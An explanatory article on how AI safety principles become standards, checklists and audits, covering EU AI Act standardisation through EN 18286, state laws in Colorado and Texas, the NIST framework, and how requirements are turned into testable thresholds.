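# How regulators turn AI safety principles into standards, checklists and audits

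## From a principle to something that can be checked

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly state aims. A system must be safe, accurate and secure, people must oversee it, and the firm that sells it must manage its risks. Safety law for aircraft, medicines, food and power stations uses similar words. An engineer can't work out from these words alone what to build, nor can an inspector work out what to look for. Regulators, standards bodies and firms supply the detail in technical standards, codes of practice, checklists, audit schemes, and rules on which later changes to a product need fresh approval. A technical standard sets out requirements, methods or tests that the members of a standards body have agreed on, and following it is voluntary unless a law gives it force. What a safety law means in practice depends a good deal on who writes these documents and how much the documents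 leave for the firm to decide.

### The chain, worked through once

Six steps lead from an aim to a decision. A *principle* is a broad statement of what a product or firm must achieve, with no method or threshold. A *requirement* is specific enough for an inspector to determine whether a product meets it. A *measure* is the number or observation used as a proxy for the quality at issue. A *test* is the procedure that produces a value for the measure. *Evidence* is the record of the test and anything else relevant to the case. *Judgement* is the decision, by someone with the authority to make it, on whether the evidence is good enough.

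The principle that a system must be accurate enough for its purpose can't be checked until somebody settles the purpose. For example, hypothetical software might examine photographs of the retina and pick out the diabetic patients who need an eye specialist. It would need to be more accurate if it replaced a human reader than if it only sorted the reader's queue. If it replaced the reader, the requirement might be that it catches at least nine in ten of the patients who need a specialist and wrongly flags no more than two in ten of those who do not.

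Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, would be a bad measure here, because if one patient in ten is ill, a program that never flags anybody is right nine times out of ten. So the requirement uses two measures: the share of ill patients the program finds (sensitivity) and the share of healthy patients it flags (the false-alarm rate). Both depend on who counts as ill, which a panel of three specialists might decide.

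The developer tests the software on photographs of 1,000 patients from ordinary clinics, 100 of whom are ill. None of these patients are in the training data. The test record lists the software version, the clinics, the dates and the results. The software found 93 of the 100 ill patients and wrongly flagged 150 of the 900 healthy ones, or 17 per cent. These measured rates meet the required thresholds, but with only 100 ill patients, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 86 to 97 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). A regulator who required the bottom of that range to be above 90 per cent would reject the software on the same evidence.

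The average can also hide differences between age groups. Suppose 20 of the ill patients were over 75, and five of the seven missed cases were among them. The software then finds 75 per cent of the older patients and 97.5 per cent of the rest. Whether it passes depends on whether the requirement applies to each age group separately.

Some of these decisions are technical. A statistician can work out how many patients the test needs, and an auditor can confirm that the photographs were new to the software. Others are value judgements that more data will not settle. One is how many needless referrals to accept to avoid one missed case. Another is whether thin evidence should count against the seller, or against patients who might otherwise wait months for a human reader. Whoever writes "90 per cent" into a document has made the first of these judgements, often without saying so.

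Principles about people are harder to take down the chain, because "people must oversee the system" has no obvious unit. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a 2026 law on automated decisions about jobs, homes, loans and similar matters, gets part of the way with a definition of "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have authority to override the decision and training for the task, must consider the relevant evidence, and must not "default to the system output". An inspector can check authority and training from a personnel file. Defaulting to the output is another matter. It needs a measure, such as how often reviewers overrule the system, and the act contains none. (Nor would that one be easy to read, since a low figure might mean rubber-stamping or might mean good software.)

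### Kinds of rule

Requirements differ in how much the policymaker specifies in advance. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of driving. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule. The policymaker has already decided what counts as safe driving, so drivers know what is required and enforcement takes little judgment. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. Each driver interprets it, and the authorities decide afterwards, case by case, whether the interpretation was acceptable. Most real requirements fall somewhere between the two, and a single law can contain both vague and exact ones.

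Rules can also be classified by the stage of a firm's activity they govern. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides that activity into planning, acting and output, and matches a type of rule to each stage. Prescriptive rules, which the paper calls technology-based, govern the acting stage by specifying equipment or steps. Performance-based rules govern output by requiring a result and letting the firm choose how to achieve it. Management-based rules govern planning by requiring the firm to study its own hazards, write down how it will control them, and usually keep records of having done so. For the retina software, a prescriptive rule might fix the type of camera, a performance-based rule would be the nine-in-ten threshold, and a management-based rule would require the developer to run a documented procedure for finding and correcting errors.

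Some scholars use "performance-based" and "management-based" as other names for principle-based regulation, but the categories only partly overlap. The nine-in-ten threshold, for example, is performance-based but as specific as a speed limit.

Coglianese and Lazer also worked out when each type of rule is suitable. If firms in an industry work in similar ways and their technology is stable, the regulator can find one good method and prescribe it to everyone. If the regulator can measure the harm cheaply, a performance-based rule is usually better, since firms will look for the cheapest way to comply. They see a strong case for management-based rules when an industry's methods are varied or fast-changing and its harms are hard to measure. Advanced AI seems to meet these conditions.

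Food safety is a clear example. Inspectors in American meat plants traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant must list what could go wrong at every stage of processing and identify the points at which it can control those hazards. For each point, the plant sets a limit, states how and how often staff will check it, and plans what to do if a reading crosses the limit. Inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples, but the plant can start without having its plan approved. The system covers every step from identifying a hazard to recording the checks, and the firm writes most of it, including the limits.

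Such a system can fail if the firm plans and then does nothing. Massachusetts allows this. Its Toxics Use Reduction Act requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to produce a plan for using less and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but they don't have to carry out the plan, and the public cannot see it. Coglianese and Lazer expect that firms will not carry out costly plans unless the regulator can make them both plan seriously and follow through.

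### Principles first, under close oversight

Schuett and colleagues apply this reasoning to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or beyond the level of the most capable existing ones. Specific rules give developers certainty and are cheap to enforce. But they depend on the rule-maker knowing which behaviour is safe, go out of date quickly as the field changes, and encourage box-ticking or gaming. Principles can be used before anyone knows the right method, and they leave the search for one to the people with the most expertise. However, they give firms less certainty, are more expensive to enforce, and create gaps in accountability because firms become partly responsible for deciding what their duty means.

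They recommend that policymakers begin by mandating high-level principles, along with specific rules where practice already supports them. Regulators and third parties should closely monitor how developers comply, and governments should urgently build up regulators' capacity. As good practice becomes established, the requirements should in most cases become more specific.

Regulation can also move from detailed requirements towards principles. American nuclear regulators made this shift from the 1990s, once it had become clear that the detailed requirements were burdensome and had not prevented serious accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out that the comparison with AI is imperfect. Because the US military had developed nuclear technology, nuclear regulators began with more expertise than the industry, whereas AI regulators have less expertise than the companies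 developing AI.

The case for starting with principles rests on seven assumptions. The risks are poorly understood and changing fast. Many safety practices are immature. Developers are best placed to improve those practices, but their incentives do not match the public interest. Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information, but they can assess a company's practices better than they could write detailed rules. Developers can tolerate legal uncertainty. Its proponents concede that anyone who rejects these assumptions may have good reason to prefer more rules.

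One objection is that a vague duty favors the firm it binds, because the firm chooses the measure, the test population and the threshold. A regulator who disagrees has to show, case by case, that the firm's interpretation was wrong, even though the firm knows the system far better. Several of the seven assumptions make this problem worse. If incentives diverge and regulators know little, a firm has a motive to interpret its duties in its own favor and a fair chance of getting away with it. Close oversight is supposed to prevent that, but a regulator short of expertise and access cannot yet provide it. The proposal therefore works only if regulators gain that expertise and access at about the same time as the duties take effect.

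Much therefore depends on the assumption that regulators can judge a practice they could not have specified. This is plausible in a meat plant, where an inspector who could never have designed the production line can still send a sample to a laboratory. Where safety practices are immature, which is another assumption on the same list, there may be no settled laboratory test, and the regulator then judges the firm's argument instead of its product.

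Detailed rules would not fix the imbalance. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut emissions during it, which Schuett and colleagues cite as a stark example of gaming. And a regulator who knows less than the industry will probably need the industry's help to write the rules. The complaint is right about principles that stand alone, because a broad duty comes close to self-regulation if the regulator has no power to see the firm's test records and run tests independently. It has much less force where the law grants those powers.

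### How a voluntary document gains force

Most safety regimes state a requirement in general terms in a statute and spell it out in a voluntary standard, so the law can stay stable while the standard supplies the detail. The standard then needs legal or commercial weight, which it can gain in six common ways.

- A legislature can cite the document in a statute, as the Texas Legislature did when it ordered a code of ethics for public bodies' use of AI that "aligns with" a named federal framework.
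- In the EU, a firm that follows certain European standards enjoys a presumption of conformity, so that authorities treat it as meeting the legal duties those standards cover until someone shows otherwise.
- A regulator can publish a method as an acceptable means of compliance, one recognised way of meeting a rule though not the only one, which is common in aviation.
- A licensing authority can make the document a condition of permission to operate, as with the detailed guidelines that American nuclear operators must follow to obtain a licence.
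- A large buyer, often a government, can write the document into its procurement contracts, and suppliers who want the business will comply.
- A law can offer a defence, or a presumption of reasonable care, to a firm that follows a named framework.

The last route has attracted the most attention in US state law, where the framework is usually the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, published it in 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations on identifying, measuring and managing the risks of their AI systems. NIST added a companion document on generative AI in 2024. The framework is management-based and sets no pass mark for any system.

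Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required firms to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and, according to LawFuel, to run risk management programmes aligned to the NIST framework or to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, also lists a safe harbour tied to the same two documents. In May 2026, weeks before the act was due to start, the state replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, and Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, confirms that the original will not take effect. The new law, which starts on 1 January 2027, centres on notices, explanations and human review. It names no framework, and complying with it is no defence under any other law. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), lawyers at Goodwin still expect businesses to keep using governance frameworks to demonstrate reasonable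 care. If they are right, the NIST framework will carry some weight in Colorado as evidence, although the new law does not guarantee this.

Texas has such a promise, in force since 1 January 2026, according to the code that the Texas Legislature publishes. Under the Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback from others, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. Only the internal review depends on substantial compliance with NIST's generative AI document or another recognised framework. A firm that followed NIST faithfully but never noticed its violation would therefore gain nothing from this clause. Morgan Lewis' *Texas Joins the Emerging Landscape of State Level AI Governance* (2025) describes the protection more broadly, listing substantial compliance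 with the NIST framework as a protection in its own right.

The defence also matters only late in the enforcement process, because the act presumes reasonable care until the attorney general rebuts it, and a firm that fixes a violation and documents the fix within 60 days of notice faces no action. During an investigation, the attorney general can ask for a system's performance metrics, its known limitations and a description of how the firm monitors it, but the act sets no threshold for judging them. Best Lawyers, a legal directory that publishes commentary, expects the first investigation over biased outcomes to force the courts to reconcile the act's conflicting instructions on how to interpret it, and regards safe-harbour records as the strongest protection until then.

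Federal action could still change the legal position in both states. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that the main attempts over the past year to override state AI laws were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. However, one of its two sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive.

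## How a European AI standard is written and given legal force

The European Union (EU) has built its product safety law around the presumption of conformity since 1985. That year it began to limit its product laws to "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to European standards. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, extends this method to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they are used in areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products, such as medical devices, that the older EU safety laws listed in Annex I cover.

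Articles 9 to 15 of the Act contain the essential requirements, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires the provider, the firm that puts the system on the market under its own name, to run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures, roles and records for ensuring its products comply. Most of these requirements are stated as general principles. Article 15, for instance, calls for an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure.

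So far only one standard written to meet such a duty, EN 18286:2026 on quality management systems, has gained legal force.

### From the request to the Official Journal

In May 2023, while the AI Act was still a bill, the European Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a formal request for standards, M/593. CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies that work jointly on AI. CENELEC covers electrical technology. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with M/613, which fits the final text of the Act. The Commission wants standards on ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

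The European Commission described the rest of the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national standards body and work in smaller groups, one of which handles quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They attend meetings, explain what the Act means and warn of problems that would stop a standard from being accepted, but they have no vote and do not draft.

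For quality management, the Commission rejected the use of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that Colorado's abandoned 2024 act would have recognised, although adopting it might have saved the committee a lot of work. The Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what a management system is for. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A firm could therefore manage its risks well in ISO's sense and still neglect people outside the firm, whom the Act is meant to protect.

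Once a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to a public enquiry, and anyone may comment through them. The members of CEN and CENELEC then hold a formal vote, and the standard is ratified if it passes. The enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July.

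A published standard does not yet have any special status under the Act. The Commission first assesses it against a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. A standard should be consistent with the law, avoid reinterpreting it, and leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the firm. EN 18286 fits that last criterion poorly, since Article 17 is a duty about how the firm organises itself. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the drafts then in progress. They complained mainly about how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and the standards' structure and scope.

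If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that matches clauses of the standard to articles of the Act. It did this for EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, by Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The European Parliament or a member state may formally object that a standard does not fully meet the law's requirements, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

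### What a provider gets

The presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof. If an authority doubts the quality management system of a provider that follows EN 18286, the authority has to show that the system falls short of Article 17. The standard is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it would have to show that its system meets the article.

The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the cited standard, or the cited part of it, covers. If a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants fully follows EN 18286, authorities must presume that its quality management system complies with the Act. They need not presume that its training data meet Article 10 or that the rankings are accurate enough for Article 15, because no cited standard yet covers either. The firm must still complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for establishing before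 sale that the whole system meets the Act.

CEN-CENELEC called EN 18286 a harmonised standard in July. That was correct in the sense that its experts had written the standard at the Commission's request to support an EU law, but a firm that adopted it that month gained no presumption of conformity until October.

Some EU product laws also let a manufacturer who applies harmonised standards choose an assessment procedure without a notified body, the outside assessor authorised by a member state. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirmed that this choice remains available when the product contains a high-risk AI system. If a standard is missing, such a manufacturer can therefore lose this choice as well as legal certainty.

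If the standards bodies fail to deliver, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write *common specifications*, its own technical rules, which carry the same presumption as a cited standard. It may do so if, for example, the bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline, or deliver a text that deals inadequately with fundamental rights, and no suitable standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. Common specifications are harder to ignore than standards because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

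By February 2026 two deadlines for the standards had passed, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write common specifications. It valued the standards process for capturing current technical knowledge and the agreement of industry and society, and might issue guidance to fill the gaps instead. It would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. The threat of common specifications therefore looks weak, because the Commission would need to start work on them well before the high-risk rules apply, yet it intends to wait for the standards bodies' work.

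### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

The standards were originally due in April 2025. That month, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that CEN-CENELEC was behind schedule and expected to finish in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission extended the deadline in June to August 2025, and CEN-CENELEC missed that deadline too.

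In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on emergency measures, set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group, drawn from experts already active in the work, to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The ordinary working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the members would skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would go into the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 would begin preparing immediately after publication.

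The objection to the emergency measures is that they weaken consensus, the main reason for trusting a private committee to write the standard. Normally, people who dislike a clause can argue against it while the working group is drafting, and the drafters deal with comments from the enquiry before the members vote. Under the emergency measures, most of the experts see a draft late, and a flaw may be published even if a critic has correctly pointed it out. If the Commission then cites the standard, providers can rely on the flawed clause until a new version replaces it.

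CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that every draft would still go through the working groups, and that the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. This addresses the worry about openness better than the worry about consensus, because everyone can still comment but the standard can be published before anyone deals with the comments. The remaining safeguard is the assessment by the Commission, which might catch a clause that contradicts the Act but is less likely to catch one that is lawful but poorly chosen.

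The measures were also too slow for the timetable that justified them. Their target was the last quarter of 2026, but most high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. So on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the law. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in JTC 21, reported that the Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards.

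The legislators chose fixed dates over a floating one, which would have given the standards bodies, and the firms whose staff sit on their committees, some influence over when the law began to bind those firms. Regulation 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026 and published on 24 July, postponed the rules for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027 and delayed those for AI in the products covered by Annex I by a year, to 2 August 2028. Parliament and Council gave the late standards as a reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and producing guidance. They also told the Commission to have the supporting documents ready in good time, but set no penalty if it doesn't.

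If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply, it may go on selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Postponing the rules for the Annex III uses by sixteen months therefore increases the number of systems that the rules may not reach for years.

According to the European Parliament's briefing, EN 18286 was the only cited standard as of October 2026, and the others were still in development. Drafts on sale that summer included iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on logging, and *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, both in Slovenian editions dated 1 July 2026. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models. It points their providers to a voluntary code of practice, which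 gives no presumption of conformity.

EN 18286 took about three months to get from adoption to citation. If CEN-CENELEC adopts the remaining standards by the end of 2026 and the Commission assesses them as quickly, providers will have roughly eight months to apply them before December 2027. But assessment may take longer, because the Commission will have several standards to assess at once and some are more technical than EN 18286, which covers management procedures. The postponement makes the October 2025 shortcuts harder to defend, since there is now time to resolve comments before publication, at least on the drafts that are furthest along.

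The same regulation calls on the Commission to request further standards, without undue delay, for firms that must comply with both the AI Act and an older product safety law. These are supposed to build on the AI Act standards that the Commission has already cited, but it has cited only one so far.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21. Euronews (2025) reported in January that the group found 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55 per cent. Almost a quarter of these worked for American companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon. About 13 members of the committee, or 9 per cent, represented civil society.

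The Commission gave the Ombudsman different figures, from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts. The two counts may conflict less than they appear to, because a self-employed consultant could be an independent in the questionnaire and a commercial member in the campaigners' count. The results also depend on who answered the questionnaire, and the working groups it covered may not have the same membership as the committee.

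Outsiders cannot resolve the difference, because the lists are not public and the questionnaire results are on an internal platform. Commission officials have access to the platform, but they cannot easily resolve it either, because the only affiliation they can see for an expert is the national body that appointed them. A French consultant working for an American software company would appear as a delegate of the French standards body.

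Corporate Europe Observatory therefore asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, with published affiliations and minutes, declarations of interest and balanced membership. It also wanted consultants to name their clients. The Commission replied that members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude the AI providers whose knowledge the work needs. It also considers it reasonable for firms to help write the standards, since they are the main users. This is a fair argument against barring industry, but not against publishing who employs each expert. The Commission said only that the effect of disclosure on CEN-CENELEC's business model would need assessing.

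Four organisations have a recognised role in European standardisation, representing interests that might otherwise go unheard. They are Small Business Standards for small firms, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and ETUC for workers. The EU gives each of them between about €366,000 and €1.65 million a year, which has to cover all their standards work, not just AI. On AI, Small Business Standards leads the working group on quality and risk management, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, while ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance.

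ANEC seems content with the first standard, EN 18286. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC said that its experts had contributed from the beginning and that the standard would strengthen safeguards for consumers. That is some evidence that a small delegation can have influence. Still, the work takes years, and the Commission acknowledges that the time, the cost and a shortage of standardisation skills make it hard for such groups to take part. A large company can assign several employees to the committee for as long as the work takes. Only the national standards bodies vote in the formal vote.

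### Engineers and fundamental rights

Better representation would not satisfy critics who think such a committee is the wrong place for some of these decisions. Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that EU policymakers appear to rely on standards to explain how firms should protect fundamental rights, while standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret those rights. European product standards have mostly dealt with matters such as whether a toy can choke a child, where most people would accept the answer of a committee of engineers and doctors. Deciding how much unequal treatment to tolerate in software that ranks job applicants also requires a value judgement that technical expertise cannot settle.

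Suppose a standard required providers of such software to compare how often it recommends men and women with similar qualifications. If the committee set a maximum gap of, say, five percentage points, it would in effect decide how much inequality an employer's software may produce before anyone has to explain it. The committee could instead tell each provider to set and document its own limit, but the provider has a stronger interest in the outcome than the committee does. The first approach fits better with the Commission's checklist, which discourages arbitrary choices. The critics' argument therefore implies that the figure should come from either the legislators, who left it out, or the Commission, through common specifications that it does not plan to write.

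The European Commission (2025) conceded in January 2025 that bringing fundamental rights into product safety law "might appear as a new challenge". It has since pointed to two safeguards, its own assessment of each standard and the right of Parliament and member states to object. These work best against a standard that plainly contradicts the Act. Where the Act asks only for something "appropriate", a gap of three points and a gap of ten might both pass. The Commission has also told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content once the standard has followed the proper procedure and meets the legal requirements. In most cases, the standards committee therefore has the final say on questions such as the size of the gap.

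### Access to the text, and to the minutes

Standards bodies finance themselves partly by selling standards. The German body, DIN (2026), offered its edition of the draft EN 18286 from €149.80. That price is trivial for a large provider, but more of an obstacle for a small firm that needs several standards, or for a rejected job applicant who wants to know what the employer's software had to comply with.

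In March 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided a case about this, *Public.Resource.Org*. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused. The Court had already treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). It now ruled that people have an overriding interest in free access to the law, and that the Commission must therefore disclose the standards on request.

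The Commission reads this ruling narrowly. It argues that a standard has legal effects, and so becomes part of EU law, only once it is cited. On this view the ruling does not cover drafts, agendas, minutes or lists of members, and the Commission must refuse requests for the drafting papers in order to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. By the same reasoning, EN 18286 has been part of EU law since 14 October 2026, and the Commission should give it to anyone who asks.

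Under the narrow reading, people gain the right to read a standard free of charge only once they can no longer change it. The Commission replies that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. That is true, but an enquiry draft doesn't show which options the committee rejected or who argued for them.

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaints about transparency and balance to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. Among other things, it objected to the Commission's statement in January 2025 that it was "not responsible for the content" of standards or for how the standards bodies produce them. Anjinho asked how this fitted with *James Elliott*, in which the Court expected the Commission to monitor the work in detail. The Commission answered that the quotation was incomplete. It accepted that it had a central role before, during and after drafting, but maintained that the standards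 bodies were responsible for the technical content.

CEN and CENELEC defended themselves in an annex to that reply. Their rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, but the two organisations said they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, with a website for JTC 21, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

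Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. The case summary, European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), explains that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho was less satisfied with the bodies' openness and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make their procedures more transparent. European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made this request public two days later. An Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, so the Commission could decline to press the standards bodies for more openness, and CEN and CENELEC could finish the remaining AI standards without publishing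 their minutes.

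## From a legal duty to a clause an auditor can check

Article 17 of the AI Act lists thirteen things that a provider's quality management system must include, most of them in a line or two. EN 18286 expands the list into about fifty pages. It is the best example of how a sentence of law becomes something an auditor can ask for, because it is the only AI standard the Commission has cited.

National standards bodies sell the published text. Only the public enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), is free to read in full, so the clause numbers and wording given here come from the draft, and some may have changed. A catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that the scope statement did change. The final version adds that the standard is mainly for providers of high-risk systems, and it no longer lists "improvement" among the things the standard covers.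 The draft was inconsistent about improvement, which clause 4.1 required and clause 10.3 only recommended.

### How the standard is built

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Under clause 4, the provider works out which laws apply, decides which of its AI systems the quality management system will cover, and writes a strategy for complying. Clauses 5 to 7 deal with managers' responsibilities, planning, staff and communication. Clause 8 covers the development of an AI system from the first idea through design, testing and documentation, and clause 9 covers suppliers, later changes, monitoring and incidents. Under clause 10, the provider reviews whether the whole quality management system works.

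In these clauses, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An auditor can record a nonconformity only where a firm has failed to meet a requirement.

Annex ZA links the clauses to the Act, and so determines which duties the presumption of conformity covers. The draft's table matches clauses to duties as follows.

| Duty in Article 17(1) | Clauses in the draft |
|---|---|
| Opening sentence: have a documented quality management system | 4.1–4.4, 5.1, 5.3 |
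| (a) Strategy for compliance, including handling of modifications | 4.4, 9.3.1–9.3.3 |
| (b) Design, design control and design verification | 8.3.1, 8.3.2 |
| (c) Development, quality control and quality assurance | 8.4 |
| (d) Examination, testing and validation | 8.4 |
| (e) Choice of technical specifications | 4.4 |
| (f) Data management | 8.5 |
| (g) Risk management system | 8.1 |
| (h) Post-market monitoring | 9.4 |
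| (i) Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 |
| (j) Communication with authorities and others | 7.3 |
| (k) Record-keeping | 4.5, 8.7 |
| (l) Resources, including security of supply | 7.1, 9.2 |
| (m) Accountability of managers and staff | 5.3 |

The provider gets the presumption for point (g) only if its risk management system also complies with Article 9, and the Commission has not yet cited a standard for that article. The table has no entry for the clauses on staff competence, quality objectives or the firm's internal reviews, but a provider can't skip them because clause 4.1 requires a system that follows the whole document.

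### Why quality means compliance

The draft defines quality as a set of characteristics that fulfils regulatory requirements. A note adds that this differs from ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, where customers' expectations count. The committee adapted its definitions from ISO texts and recorded what it cut. It removed "degree of" from the definition of quality, so a system either meets the law or does not. It also removed needs that are "generally implied" from the definition of a requirement, leaving only those that are stated and obligatory.

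Software that ranks job applicants illustrates the reason. The employer is the customer, but the software might harm the applicants. An employer could be happy with a product that puts everyone with a career break at the bottom of the list, since it saves recruiters time. Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter article on the draft, that the definition surprises many people who have not encountered quality management written for regulators.

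Defining quality as compliance means the standard can be no more exact about quality than the Act, which requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

### What was wrong with ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, before the final text of the Act. According to Smith, the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act. The conflict over the meaning of "risk" was one of at least three problems.

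ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation as a whole, so a firm can use it to show that it governs its AI work sensibly. Product safety law instead concerns whether each system on sale meets the requirements. The law firm CMS's commentary, *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, attributes the structure of EN 18286 to this difference. The firm may run one quality management system for all its products, but each product needs its own requirements, test results and technical file.

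ISO/IEC 42001 also contains a list of controls from which the organisation selects. Smith explains that a harmonised standard may not let the provider choose arbitrarily in this way. A presumption of conformity would mean little if two firms could gain it by selecting different controls from the same list.

The committee still borrowed a good deal from ISO/IEC 42001. The draft's clauses on management commitment, quality policy and objectives are modified versions of clauses in that standard, and its clause on documenting nonconformities is identical. An annex comparing the two documents heading by heading lists no counterpart for the draft's clause 4.4, the strategy for complying with the law. A firm that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can therefore keep much of its paperwork, but it has to add that strategy and, as CMS point out, technical documentation, post-market monitoring and incident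 reporting.

CEN is separately adopting the international standard as a European one, which could cause confusion. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* lists the European edition as a draft. That edition would give no presumption of conformity unless the Commission cited it, which is unlikely given the Commission's objections.

### A firm that ranks job applicants

Suppose a firm sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates for an employer's recruiters. Article 17(1)(b) requires the firm to have "techniques, procedures and systematic actions" for design and design control. An auditor could check little against that phrase alone.

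Clause 8.3 divides the duty into steps. The firm first determines the intended purpose. It might write that the software ranks applicants for office jobs, and that a recruiter reads at least the top fifth of the list and can open every file. Next it writes the "AI system requirements", which turn its legal duties into explicit features that engineers can design for. These must be complete, unambiguous, free of conflicts with each other, and possible to verify or validate. "The ranking shall be fair" would fail, because no test could show whether the software meets it. The firm might instead require that, among applicants whom a panel of recruiters has judged qualified, the share of women who reach the top fifth be at most five percentage points below the share of men. The firm must review and approve the requirements before the first sale. It also writes a specification that meets them, which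 covers, for example, which parts of an application the model may read.

Points (c) and (d) of Article 17(1) both lead to clause 8.4, on verification and validation. Verification checks whether the software meets its specification. The firm needs a test plan with a method, reproducible conditions, and "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the result. Suppose the firm tests the software on past applications from 1,000 qualified women and 1,000 qualified men, and 374 women and 410 men reach the top fifth. The gap is 3.6 percentage points, so the software passes.

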